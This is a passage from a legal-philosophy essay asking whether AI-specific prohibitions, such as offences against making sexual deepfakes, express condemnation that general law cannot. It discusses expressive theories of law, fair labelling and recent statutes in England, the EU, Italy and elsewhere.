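# Whether AI-specific prohibitions express something that general law cannot

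## The laws in dispute and the argument for new ones

Over the past few years, legislatures in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia have passed laws against harms people do with artificial intelligence, especially the making of fake sexual images of real people. Much of this conduct was already unlawful under general law, meaning offences and liability rules that do not depend on the technology used, such as those covering fraud, harassment and injury from defective products. Defenders of the new laws often reply that the old ones leave gaps or are hard to enforce. Some also argue that a new law lets the state name a wrong that older law leaves unnamed, and so condemn it properly. Legal theorists call this the law's expressive function, the message a law carries about the conduct it governs, as distinct from the penalties it imposes. The dispute is over how far this function can justify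 AI-specific laws.

In an invented case set in England in December 2026, a man copies a holiday photograph of a colleague from her social media page and runs it through an app that replaces clothing with nudity. The result is a sexual deepfake, meaning a realistic fake sexual or intimate image, video or audio recording of an identifiable person. He sends it to three people at work in a single message and asks nobody for money. The colleague hears about it a week later.

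### What the older laws reach

The image is a kind of lie, but fraud law does not cover the wrong it does to her. Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, a prosecutor must prove that the man dishonestly made a false representation, that he knew it was or might be untrue or misleading, and that he meant by making it to gain something or expose someone else to a loss. If he passed the image off as real, he may well have done the first two things. But section 5 limits gain and loss to money or other property, so the charge fails on the third. If he had sold the picture as genuine, he would have committed fraud, but his conviction would record a wrong done to his customers, not to her.

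Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, and "article" includes a computer program. Parliament was therefore willing to punish software suppliers two decades ago, though only in connection with fraud.

Harassment fits the harm better. Under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, a prosecutor must prove a course of conduct that amounts to harassment of the colleague, and that the man knew this or ought to have known it, judged by what a reasonable person with the same information would think. Money is irrelevant, and alarm or distress is enough. But section 7 defines a course of conduct towards one person as conduct on at least two occasions, and one message to three recipients looks like one occasion. A prosecutor could try counting the making of the image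 as one occasion and the sending as another, though it is hard to see how making an image in private, without her knowledge, harasses her. Three messages on three different days would make a much stronger case, and might even amount to stalking, since the Act's examples of stalking include publishing material that relates, or purports to relate, to a person.

The maximum prison sentence for the basic harassment offence is six months. The colleague can also sue over harassment that has happened or that she has reason to expect, and a court can award damages for anxiety as well as financial loss.

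A product liability claim would instead be against the company behind the app. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets consumers claim for personal injury and some property damage without proving fault, according to *Product liability* (2026) by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales. The claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. The colleague would struggle to meet nearly all of the requirements. The regime applies to physical products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and this one is an app. Her injury is humiliation, and the app arguably did what its makers built it to do.

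Some of this may change. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed extending "product" to software and AI systems and creating a new framework for psychiatric harm, but it does not expect to make final recommendations until late 2027. The European Union has already legislated. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the 2024 directive, the new rules count software as a product and cover "medically recognised damage to psychological health", for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still prove defect, damage and the link between them, although a judge may lighten the burden where proof is excessively difficult. A woman who is humiliated but not ill would still recover nothing for psychological damage.

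The offence that does cover the man's conduct is newer and narrower. Since 31 January 2024, the *Online Safety Act 2023* has made it an offence to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state without that person's consent. Sending a single message is enough to commit it. The maximum sentence is two years if he meant to alarm, distress or humiliate her, or acted for someone's sexual gratification, and otherwise about six months. Making the image remained lawful for another two years. The Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* recounts that the Law Commission had advised against criminalising the making of such images because it thought the harm came from publication or the fear of it.

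Parliament then changed course in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Ministers were slow to bring the offence into force, doing so on 6 February 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, had generated sexualised images of real people. The law firm Wiggin says in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) that the controversy forced the government to act.

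### Five kinds of new rule

The English offences of making and sharing are conduct offences, which apply to the person who makes, requests or shares the harmful material. Legislatures have at least four other instruments, including tool offences and market bans. A tool offence applies to whoever makes or supplies the means of producing the material, as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does for generators of intimate images. A market ban keeps a type of system off the market, with fines for companies that break it. The EU added one to its AI Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives its starting date as 2 December 2026.

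Italy enacted an aggravating factor, which raises the sentence for an existing offence, in *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), published in its official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale. California created a liability category, which gives injured people a new ground on which to sue, for "companion chatbots", AI systems that simulate human-like relationships. *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), by the law firm Olshan, sets out the terms of this liability category.

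| Kind of rule | Example | In force | Sanction | Names AI in its text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct offence | *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, England and Wales: creating or requesting a purported intimate image | 6 February 2026 | Six months, or 51 weeks once a 2003 provision takes effect | No |
| Tool offence | *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, England and Wales: making or supplying a generator of such images | 29 June 2026 | Up to three years | No |
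| Market ban | EU AI Act, Article 5: systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
| Aggravating factor | Italy, Law 132 of 2025: use of AI in committing an offence | 10 October 2025 | A heavier sentence for the underlying offence | Yes |
| Liability category | California companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees | Yes |

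A single statute can combine several of these. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Tennessee's SB 1493 makes it a felony of the most serious class to knowingly train AI to, for example, simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and also lets people sue for $150,000. Engine lobbies for start-ups and is critical of the law, so its summary is unlikely to be generous.

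Countries with the same kind of rule set very different maximum sentences. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, compared offences covering sexual deepfakes of adults around the world. In the invented case, the maximum for making the image would be one year in Texas or the Netherlands, two in South Australia, three in New South Wales, five in Florida and seven in South Korea. South Korea could also imprison the three recipients for up to three years if they saved the image or merely watched it. Canada instead widened its existing offence of distributing intimate images, which carries a maximum of ten years for sending them. In Bailie's account, it has nothing comparable for making them.

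These are maximum sentences, and judges may impose far less. Bailie also points out that each legislature fits new offences to its existing criminal law, so a high maximum in one country may reflect a generally severe code. The laws also differ in substance. Irish prosecutors must show that the man intended harm or was reckless about it, whereas in several other countries the test is now only whether the woman consented. Denmark has drafted a right over one's own voice and likeness in copyright law, while English law treats the same act as a sexual offence. Legislatures have not yet agreed on which wrong a new law should name.

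### Laws that name AI and laws that AI prompted

Three of the laws in the table mention AI and two do not, although ministers, journalists and campaigners tend to call them all AI laws. The English tool offence applies to anyone who makes or supplies a "thing" for generating purported intimate images, which includes programs and services. The section never mentions AI, but AI clearly prompted it. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it would capture "apps, websites, AI models, bots and more". The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* likewise describes a ban on "AI-models" optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, but the section itself, headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, refers only to "a thing".

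"AI-specific prohibition" can mean either a rule that names AI in its text or one that a legislature enacted to deal with AI, whatever its text contains. The difference affects what conduct is criminal. Someone who made the same picture by hand in an image editor would commit the English offence of creation, because the test is whether the result appears to be a photograph or film of the person. The offence would not cover an explicit pencil sketch. But South Australia's offence concerns depictions generated by AI, so the method is part of the crime.

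Italy's aggravating factor comes closest to a purely expressive rule. It applies, among other cases, when the use of AI hindered public or private defence or made the consequences of a crime worse. Italian judges could already increase sentences on very similar grounds. *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell'intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025* therefore calls the new factor partly "redundant" and attributes it to the legislature's wish to stress the danger of AI as an instrument of harm. The same law also contains a more ordinary addition, the offence of unlawfully spreading content generated or altered with AI, which Picotti discusses in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*.

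### The argument and its rivals

Laid out in full, the expressive case for such laws has five premises.

1. Laws express condemnation. A conviction and sentence do more than make the offender worse off. They deliver censure, which is formal public blame.
2. The state owes offenders, victims and the public an accurate label. Criminal lawyers call this fair labelling: the offence on someone's record should fairly represent the kind and degree of wrong that person did. A conviction for harassment would tell a later reader that the man had pestered his colleague, and would leave out anything sexual.
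3. Some wrongs that people do with AI differ in kind from the wrongs that general offences name.
4. General law cannot express that difference by other means, such as a judge's remarks on sentencing or a longer sentence.
5. Expressing it does enough good to outweigh the costs. The good might be deterrence, a change in what people think acceptable, or deserved stigma, the loss of standing that follows a conviction. The costs include badly drawn offences that leave gaps and prosecutors who settle for a lesser charge because it has the right name.

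The argument concludes that legislatures should enact AI-specific prohibitions. Its premises about condemnation and labelling would support renaming any badly labelled offence, whether or not AI was involved. Only the premise about wrongs that differ in kind concerns AI, and it has a weaker and a stronger version, matching the two senses above. The weaker version is that nobody had given the wrong a proper name until cheap software made it common, which is enough to defend a rule that AI merely prompted. Defending a rule that names AI requires the stronger version, that using AI changes the wrong itself, so that a hand-edited picture and a generated one deserve different labels. Evidence for the weaker version is often presented as proof of the stronger one.

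One rival answer is to rely on general law and let courts apply it to new facts. Two current lawsuits over Grok take this approach. In London the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing Grok's maker, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), over sexualised images of her that users generated. She claims misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. The company has taken down some of the images. For the rest, as Claims Journal reported in *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), it argues that reasonable viewers would see that the pictures are fictitious, so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. The argument may well fail, but the company can make it only because Asato has had to plead the wrong as a breach of privacy, and a defendant can answer a privacy claim by saying that a fake reveals nothing.

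In California four people are bringing a proposed class action against the same company. One of them had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself and found Grok's altered version in public the next day, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The original complaint made eleven claims, including product liability, negligence, public nuisance and defamation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*. Eleven claims for one kind of act could mean that general law is well equipped, or that none of its categories quite fits. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, a ruling that does not decide whether the claims are valid.

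The other alternative is to widen general law, defining the wrong by the act or its effect rather than the technology used. Canada did roughly this with its intimate images offence. The same choice arises in civil law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill, would classify chatbots as products and make their providers liable for injuries regardless of how careful they were. The Law Commission would instead change the general definition of "product" and include AI systems as one example among several.

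People who would rely on general law mostly reject the third or fourth premise, arguing either that the wrong is an old one or that a judge can mark what is new about it. Those who would widen the law can grant that the wrong was unnamed and needs a new name, but they deny that the name should mention AI. Despite talk of banning AI tools, the UK Parliament has so far drafted its offences as they would, without naming AI.

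## What it means for a law to express something

The expressive case for AI-specific prohibitions assumes that laws express condemnation. People who talk about a law's message may mean that punishment consists partly of condemnation, that a state does wrong when it acts from the wrong attitude, or that announcing a rule changes how people behave. Someone can accept any one of these claims without the others, and each would give a legislature a different reason to make sexual deepfakes a crime.

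### Condemnation, attitudes and behaviour

The claim about punishment is the least disputed. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that condemnation separates a punishment from a mere penalty. A driver who pays a £70 parking ticket and a shoplifter who pays a £70 fine lose the same amount, but a court publicly blames only the shoplifter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, an authority can issue a parking ticket to deter people or recover its costs without meaning to condemn anyone, whereas a conviction and sentence express censure even when their main purpose is deterrence. *Punishment as Language*, an article on views of this kind, describes the message as society's condemnation of the crime. The philosopher Antony Duff thinks punishment should also address offenders as people who can understand the blame, repent and make peace with the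 people they wronged.

This supports the case for AI-specific laws less than it may seem to, because any conviction expresses condemnation. If a court convicted the man in the invented case of harassing his colleague, it would publicly blame him, and the remaining dispute would be over whether it had blamed him for the right thing. A court cannot blame him at all if no offence applies, which was the position in England until February 2026 for a man who made such an image and kept it to himself.

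In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the law professor Richard Pildes hold that an action can be wrong because of the attitude it shows, apart from its effects. If neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you have the same mess to clear up as if the wind had blown the bottles there. But the neighbours have also shown that they don't care about you, which Anderson and Pildes call an expressive harm.

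They think American courts already reason this way about governments. Richmond, Virginia, annexed nearby land, which cut the black share of its population from 52% to 42%. It then switched to elections by ward, which gave black voters power in proportion to their numbers. In 1975 the US Supreme Court found no discriminatory effect but held that the annexation would still be unlawful if the city had meant it to discriminate.

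On this view, an act can express something even if nobody receives a message or intends to send one. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her plan to steal a purse, though she hopes nobody notices them. A legislature could therefore wrong women by the way it treats deepfakes even if hardly anyone was paying attention.

The claim about behaviour is a prediction, and it does depend on people paying attention. The economist Robert Cooter argues in *Expressive Law and Economics* that a law can tip social norms from one stable state into another without changing anyone's values. Imagine ten people in an office who all dislike sexual deepfakes, but each of whom will object to one only if at least four others would. If they all expect silence, nobody objects, and a man passing one round concludes that his colleagues don't mind. If they all expect objections, all ten object. Either state can last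 indefinitely. A well-publicised law could move the office from silence to objection by changing what each person expects of the rest, without changing their values, since all ten disapproved from the start.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams stresses two other ways a law can influence behavior through what it expresses. A sign showing which driver should give way works without police because neither driver wants a collision and both can see the sign. Legislators also reveal information when they pass a law, for example that a practice is more dangerous than people thought or that most of their constituents disapprove of it.

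The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has moved between the claims about attitudes and behaviour. According to Adler's *Expressive theories of law*, Sunstein first suggested that a society might insist on an antidiscrimination law for expressive reasons, without knowing whether it helped minorities. By 1996 he had backed away from this position. Some people objected to emissions trading because it treats nature as an ordinary good with a price, but Sunstein did not think this a good objection if trading saved billions of dollars for the same environmental protection. He still thought that officials should attend to what their laws express because it can shape social norms, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

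### Does the message matter in itself?

Matthew Adler, a law professor, wrote the best-known attack on expressive theories. He asked why the meaning of an official's action should affect whether the action is right. As Koppelman (2001) describes it in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, Adler starts with a very simple moral theory, that officials should satisfy as many preferences as possible, then adds refinements such as duties and specifically political principles. He never needs to count meaning as a factor in its own right. An insulting law may well damage someone's self-respect or social standing, but that is an effect, and it depends on facts such as whether anybody is listening.

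Adler attacks the idea that a legislature has reason to pass a law for the sake of its message even when the message does nobody any good. He does not attack the claim about behaviour, and he points out that even a utilitarian will agree that an official should say something if saying it leaves people better off.

Anderson and Pildes replied that Adler had attacked a theory they do not hold. They said he was writing about linguistic meaning, while they were writing about attitudes, which people can express without communicating anything. Adler largely agreed. In his rejoinder, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, he listed four possible meanings of "expressive theory of law", said he had criticised only the theory about linguistic meaning, and accepted that the two sides had "failed to join issue".

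Some people defend AI-specific laws because those laws *name* a wrong. This is an argument about words, so Adler's criticism applies to it even if it doesn't apply to Anderson and Pildes. Their account doesn't help this defense much either. They distinguish expressing an attitude from professing it, and ask whether a state that put up signs at public toilets reading "Jews are welcome here" would really be making Jews welcome. A legislature that puts the words "artificial intelligence" into a statute has professed concern about AI, but whether it has expressed any depends on what else it does.

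Koppelman challenges Adler with a story about a racist and antisemitic king called Rex. Rex stamps "BLACK" or "JEW" on his subjects' papers, fines them for walking in the park and proclaims them inferior. Everyone else in the kingdom thinks he is an idiot. A private fund repays all the fines, and nobody thinks any less of the people he insults, and they think no less of themselves. If Adler is right, they have nothing to complain about. Koppelman thinks they obviously do, because people want and deserve recognition from others and an insult wrongs them even when it does no further damage.

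He supports this with a real case in which tourists mistook Thurgood Marshall, the first black justice of the US Supreme Court, for a lift operator. Marshall played along and enjoyed telling the story for years, yet the tourists still had reason to be embarrassed. Koppelman allows that his point could be read as a small amendment to Adler's theory that adds recognition to the list of good consequences.

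His argument is persuasive about insults, but it doesn't extend to new offences. Rex is hostile to his own subjects, whereas a legislature that has no deepfake offence has merely failed to act. Strudler (2001) fills this gap in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law* by arguing that people who commit crimes may deserve stigma, and that a society which refused to stigmatise them would show "cold indifference" to their victims. So a state can wrong a victim by failing to blame the person who hurt her. That is a good reason to have some offence that fits what the man did, but not a reason for the offence to mention AI, since a state that punished him under a suitable general law would not be indifferent to her.

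Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, agrees with much of this but thinks ordinary ideas about harm and impermissible reasons would explain it without a special theory of law. He may be right, but it hardly matters here, because much the same kinds of conduct would count as contempt or indifference either way.

### Statutes passed for their message

German criminal lawyers have long been suspicious of laws that legislators pass mainly for the message, which they call *symbolisches Strafrecht*, or symbolic criminal law. In 1989 the jurist Winfried Hassemer, later a vice-president of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, accepted that all criminal law is partly symbolic. He objected to deception, where legislators present a statute as protection against some harm but mostly create the impression that they have acted. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control* defines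 the category similarly, by the gap between the declared purposes a law cannot achieve and its hidden ones.

The statute may become a substitute for protection. Once ministers have the credit for a new offence, they have less reason to fund the investigators needed to enforce it, and they can answer later complaints by pointing to the statute.

Frommel (2015), in *Symbolisches Strafrecht*, observes that media scandals increasingly prompt new German offences, which politicians use to show how busy they are. One example is a ban on nude pictures of adolescents that followed a scandal over Sebastian Edathy, a member of parliament. The English creation offence fits this pattern only in part. Parliament had condemned the conduct, but prosecutors could not charge anyone with the offence until public anger over Grok led ministers to bring it into force.

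The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that criminal law reaffirms values a society already holds. Günther argues in *Demokratische Transformationen des Strafrechts der Moderne* that modern legislators expect it to establish those values, and that this overstrains both the law and the people who have to obey it. If he is right, a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes is most likely to work as a statement where most people already think them wrong, which is also where the statement is least needed.

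*Die Legitimation des Rechtes durch die Erfindung des symbolischen Rechtes* (1993) criticises the German critique in turn. It objects to the concept of symbolic criminal law itself, partly because the concept can be used to support calls for more criminalisation. For example, a minister who hears that an offence is "merely symbolic" can promise more arrests and longer sentences.

It is also unclear what an unenforced law expresses. Anderson and Pildes imagine a judge who calls a vicious crime horrific and then releases the offender unpunished. The public would conclude that the judge didn't mean it, and they might reasonably conclude the same about a legislature that creates an offence nobody enforces. Yet Koppelman notes that American sodomy laws stigmatised gay people even though the police did not enforce them.

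Both observations can be true, because insulting people is easier than standing up for them. Criminalizing a group's private lives insults everyone in the group as soon as the law passes. When a legislature criminalizes a wrong against women, it makes them something like a promise, and a woman who reports the crime and never hears back will learn that the promise meant little.

### A test for specific laws

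These arguments suggest a test for any law defended for its message. What would legislators tell people by passing it that they had not already told them through general law? Whom would they be telling, and would those people hear it?

Asking what is new keeps defenders of a specific offence from crediting it with condemnation that a general offence already expresses. Asking about the audience matters because the three claims differ in the audience they require. Censure is addressed chiefly to the offender, though victims and the public hear it too. A change in norms requires many people to notice the law and to believe that others have noticed it. Anderson and Pildes's claim requires no audience, since on their view a law may manifest respect or contempt whether or not anyone is watching. Their claim faces a stricter test of what is new, because the state must actually treat people differently,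 not just use new words.

Blackburn distinguishes two senses of "send a message", which gives a reason to ask separately whether anyone would hear what a law expresses. In one sense, you have sent a message only if the audience receives and understands it. In the other, you have sent it even if they don't, as you can send a parcel that nobody opens. People who argue for new offences often use the second sense when they describe what a law expresses and the first when they describe the good it will do.

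### Does having no offence send a message?

The fullest expressive argument for criminalising sexual deepfakes is in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024), a policy briefing by Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, and Rüya Tuna Toparlak of the University of Lucerne. They wrote in July 2024, when sharing a sexual deepfake was a crime in England but making one was not, and called for an offence of making one without consent, whatever the maker's motive. They argued that such a law would tell victims, perpetrators and society as a whole that the conduct is wrong, and would help to shift attitudes. Having no such law, they wrote, "sends a message that this conduct is acceptable".

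McGlynn and Toparlak's proposed creation offence would have condemned something that no other offence did. In July 2024, neither harassment law nor the sharing offence covered a man who made an image and kept it. The addition was a little smaller than it looks. They themselves say that making these images without consent breaches data protection law, although that law exempts purely personal activity and might not have covered him. To the extent that it did, Parliament had already prohibited his conduct without condemning it.

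Their proposed message does not depend on AI. They list ordinary photo editing among the ways of making a sexually explicit deepfake, and they compare the practice to voyeurism, which predates computers. Their argument therefore supports adopting a rule in response to AI, but it gives little support to naming AI in the rule's text.

The answers about audience vary more. Victims would hear the message. A woman who goes to the police and learns that nobody has committed a crime has been told clearly how the state views what happened to her, and a new offence would change what the officer tells her.

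Companies would hear as well, because they employ lawyers who follow changes in the law. McGlynn and Toparlak report that the largest deepfake pornography site and a nudification app blocked British users after the government proposed an offence of creating sexual deepfakes in April 2024. This is striking evidence that announcing a law can have effects before anyone enforces it. But the operators were probably responding to the prospect of prosecution or trouble with regulators, rather than to shame.

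It is doubtful that the law's message reaches the men who make the images, since they would have to know about the offence and care about it. McGlynn and Toparlak cite a survey in which most people who admitted to image-based sexual abuse said that criminal penalties would have been the most effective deterrent. But those answers concern penalties, and a man can fear prison without having absorbed any message about women's autonomy.

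The claim that silence sends a message of acceptance is even weaker if sending a message requires that somebody receive it. Suppose the man with the app wrongly assumes that making the picture is already a crime. He cannot learn from the gap in the law that his conduct is acceptable unless he first finds out that the gap exists, perhaps from a news report about the campaign to close it.

Legal silence is more plausibly expressive if the question is what attitude it manifests, but even then most legal silence manifests none. English law does not punish adultery or most lies, yet few people think that Parliament approves of them. Legislators may believe that something is seriously wrong and still want the police to stay out of it. The date of a law matters too, since the statutes of 1990 could not show an attitude to nudification apps, which did not exist then.

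Silence about a wrong begins to express something once legislators know about the wrong, or ought to. Blackburn discusses teenagers who make a racket at night without thinking about their neighbours. They don't act on a principle of contempt, but they could not have behaved this way if they had respected their neighbours. A legislature can show the same disregard by not thinking about an obvious harm. Its silence is more pointed when victims have asked for a response. Anderson and Pildes argue that when the context calls for a response, failing to give one can deny recognition to the person waiting for it. They think this is why aggrieved groups so often want the state to acknowledge what happened to them, in addition to paying compensation.

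A law can also express something by treating some people differently from others. Koppelman gives the example of Vermont, which in 2000 offered same-sex couples a "civil union" with all the tangible benefits of marriage but slighted them by reserving the word "marriage" for other couples. Texas law once treated a husband's killing of his wife's lover as justified, and Feinberg thought that leaving such killings unpunished made the state complicit in them. Texas had a general law against murder but chose to exclude these victims from its protection.

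England in July 2024 met most of these conditions. The harm was well known, campaigners had asked for an offence, and the law punished similar conduct. A man who secretly filmed his colleague undressing committed voyeurism, and a man who shared a fake picture of her committed the new sharing offence. But the Law Commission had advised against making it an offence to create such an image, which gave the state a respectable reason for not doing so. One can think that advice badly mistaken, as McGlynn and Toparlak do, without reading it as approval. The lack of an offence most plausibly expressed the state's view that an unshared image was not serious enough for the criminal law. A victim could fairly resent that, though it falls some way short of telling men that the conduct is acceptable.

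McGlynn and Toparlak anticipate the complaint that a creation offence would be hard to enforce. They concede that perpetrators are difficult to identify and may live abroad, and reply that many offences are hard to enforce and that this one is needed partly for its symbolic role. German critics would object to that reply, but it is not deceptive, because McGlynn and Toparlak are open about both the symbolic purpose and the difficulty of enforcement. A minister would be deceiving women by promising that the offence would protect them and then giving the police no means to investigate it.

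None of this carries over easily to conduct that general law already covers. If a criminal clones a woman's voice and uses it to trick her father out of his savings, the Fraud Act 2006 applies, and the police will tell the father that he is the victim of a serious crime. Parliament has not created a separate offence of AI fraud, but that does not mean it has said nothing about what happened to him.

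## Fair labelling: what a conviction should say about the wrong

A court convicts a person of a particular offence, and the offence's name stays on their record after most people have forgotten the facts. Lawyers have argued for about four decades over how closely that name should match what the person did. The expressive case for AI-specific laws assumes that the state owes offenders, victims and the public an accurate label.

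The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth began the discussion in a 1981 essay about homicide, where he called his principle "representative labelling". As Plaxton explains in *Representative Labelling*, Ashworth wanted the law to distinguish killings by the nature and size of the wrong. If extenuating circumstances made a killer guilty of manslaughter, calling him a murderer would misrepresent what he had done.

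Glanville Williams (1983), in *Convictions and Fair Labelling*, gave the principle its current name. He thought it applied to both the name of the offence and the particulars of the conviction, which briefly state what the defendant did. Together, these should convey how guilty the defendant was, or at least not mislead anyone about it.

Canada's Supreme Court later gave the idea constitutional force. In Martineau (1990), it struck down a rule that allowed murder convictions for people who had not foreseen that anyone would die. Plaxton thinks the judges overreached, because he sees fair labelling as a modest ethical principle for legislators and officials.

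In all these discussions the worry was that a label might be too harsh, but lawyers now mostly use the principle for the opposite purpose. Cornford (2022), in *Beyond Fair Labelling*, observes that they nearly always cite it in favour of creating offences or keeping existing ones, although it could equally support merging offences that cover similar wrongs. The argument for a sexual deepfake offence belongs to this later use, because the worry is that a harassment conviction is too mild a label for a man who harassed his colleague with a fake nude.

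### Naming offences and dividing them

James Chalmers and Fiona Leverick published the first thorough analysis of the principle in 2008. According to the University of Glasgow's *Fair labelling in criminal law*, a summary of their project, they separated description, which is naming an offence, from differentiation, which is deciding which acts belong in it. The law could treat taking a man's wallet and tricking him into handing it over as one offence or two. Legislators have to settle that before choosing names such as "theft" and "fraud".

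Legislators can easily fix an offence's bad name by changing the heading, but a bad division of wrongs into offences is harder to fix, because any heading that covers a jumble of unlike acts will be vague. "Harassment" is a good name for persistent conduct that frightens or upsets someone. But suppose the man in the invented case had sent his picture on several different days and a court convicted him of harassment. The conviction would not distinguish his conduct from that of neighbours who shout abuse over the fence or debt collectors who ring every night, because the same offence covers them too. So when campaigners ask Parliament to name a wrong, they are usually asking for a separate offence.

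People sometimes want a particular word for its emotional force, which "murder" and "rape" have and "intentional killing" lacks. Cornford treats this as a different reason for dividing offences, one that can conflict with accuracy. For example, legislators who reserve "rape" for penetration with a penis may separate it from other sexual assaults that are just as bad.

### Who uses labels, and for what

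Chalmers and Leverick also asked whom labels are for. Offenders, victims, employers, lawyers and the general public all have some use for them, but they need different things.

An offender has an interest in a label that doesn't make him look worse than he is. Moshikaro, in *The Moral and Legal Foundations of Fair-labelling in Our Criminal Law*, bases fair labelling on this interest in reputation. Gibbs (2020), in *A criminal record*, describes Peter, who at 18 hit someone while trying to protect a pregnant woman from an attack. The magistrates called his actions commendable but convicted him of actual bodily harm and fined him £75. He went on to look for work in education, and 37 years later he still had to declare the offence. He said he had failed to get an interview for at least five jobs despite meeting every requirement.

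But reputation can't explain most recent uses of the principle. Cornford points out that legislators did not create hate-crime offences to stop people from mistaking ordinary assailants for bigots. The man with the app would have even less to complain about, since nobody who saw "harassment" on his record would guess what he had done.

Williams was thinking mainly about judges. If the man is convicted again, the judge may sentence him more heavily because of his earlier conviction. Cornford doubts that judges need much detail about old crimes, because in English law what matters is whether the earlier offence was of the same broad type. But when prosecutors charge a sexual wrong as a communications offence, the conviction does not show even the broad type.

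The particulars of the charge could address this without any new law. They could state that on 4 December the man sent three colleagues an altered photograph in which a named woman appeared naked. A judge would learn more from that line than from the name of any offence. This works less well outside court because, as Cornford notes, criminal records give only the offence. But Parliament could change what goes on the record, and unlike a new deepfake offence, that would also help people like Peter.

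A court can convict the man of harassment without deciding whether his colleague agreed to the picture. So even if the particulars of the charge fully describe what he did, the court has not formally blamed him for making or sharing a sexual image of her without her consent, and that omission matters to victims.

Employers have the weakest claim to precise labels. Cornford thinks individual convictions are poor evidence of how someone will behave. He also questions whether the state should help private firms add their own punishment to one that courts have already tried to make proportionate. But he accepts that some kinds of offending may carry a higher risk of repetition. A school considering the man for a job would reasonably want to know that his offence was sexual.

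The public needs labels to know what the law forbids and, later, to understand what someone did. Plaxton connects fair labelling with fair warning, the idea that criminal law should guide people. A man could read the harassment statute without realising that it might apply to an app that makes nude pictures. A specific offence would give clearer notice, but it would also lengthen the list of offences that everyone else has to know about, which Cornford considers a drawback.

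Victims want the court to blame the offender for what he did to them. Cornford reaches a similar result without relying on their wishes. He argues that the only sound basis for fair labelling is a duty to blame people justly, and he compares this to marking essays. An examiner should give each essay the mark it deserves, even if a higher one would encourage a struggling student. Likewise, a court that publicly blames someone should blame him for the right thing and to the right degree, whether or not anybody later uses the information. This appeal to desert explains better than reputation does why a state might replace a label that understates the wrong.

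### Labels that are too broad or too fine

Robbery is a standard example of a label that is too broad. *Robbery and the principle of fair labelling* points out that a thief who nudges someone aside to grab a handbag is guilty of the same crime as an armed gang that holds up a bank. Cornford suggests that a plainer name, such as "theft achieved by force", wouldn't solve this, because people tend to think of a category through its most typical example and would still picture the bank robbers. The article on robbery instead proposes a minimum level of force, below which the crime would be theft.

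Labels can also be too specific. Cornford argues that if every difference in blame needed its own offence, there would have to be a crime of deliberately breaking a vulnerable person's nose in planned revenge. Nobody could remember a list like that, so its labels would convey very little. People understand "manslaughter" because they know it is less serious than murder, but they could not rank four hundred kinds of assault this way. A long list would also give prosecutors more lesser charges to offer in exchange for guilty pleas.

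Cornford concludes that accurate labelling is one reason among several, and that it weighs more when the crime is serious and the difference is large. This weakens the premise that the state *owes* people an accurate label, but the complaint about sexual deepfakes still holds. English law divides its main offences by the interest the offender attacked, such as life, property or sexual autonomy, so a conviction that omits the sexual side of a sexual wrong mislabels it at the most basic level.

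English law has no general set of aggravated offences for attacks that involve a weapon or humiliate the victim, and mostly leaves judges to reflect those facts in the sentence. Unless using AI changes the wrong itself, a conviction that leaves out this method is no more misleading than one that leaves out the knife used in an attack.

### Is "fraud" an adequate label?

Fraud is a harder case for defenders of general law, because the word covers so much. In *Sorting Out White-Collar Crime*, Miriam Baer, an American law professor, calls US federal fraud law "flat" because it has no degrees. Most American states divide crimes into degrees, and people with no legal training know that first-degree murder is worse than second-degree manslaughter. Under federal fraud law, a small-time con artist bears the same label as the organiser of a Ponzi scheme or a chief executive who oversees a huge accounting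 fraud. Mail and wire fraud usually carry a maximum sentence of 20 years, but the median sentence for fraud offenders sent to prison in 2016 was two years.

Judges distinguish between frauds at sentencing, mainly by the amount of money involved. Baer thinks this only partly substitutes for dividing fraud into degrees. The sentencing guidelines are technical, and few members of the public follow them. Prosecutors also usually need show only that an aggravating fact is more likely than not, whereas they must prove the elements of an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

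Baer's argument might seem to support a separate offence of AI fraud, but I think it does the reverse.

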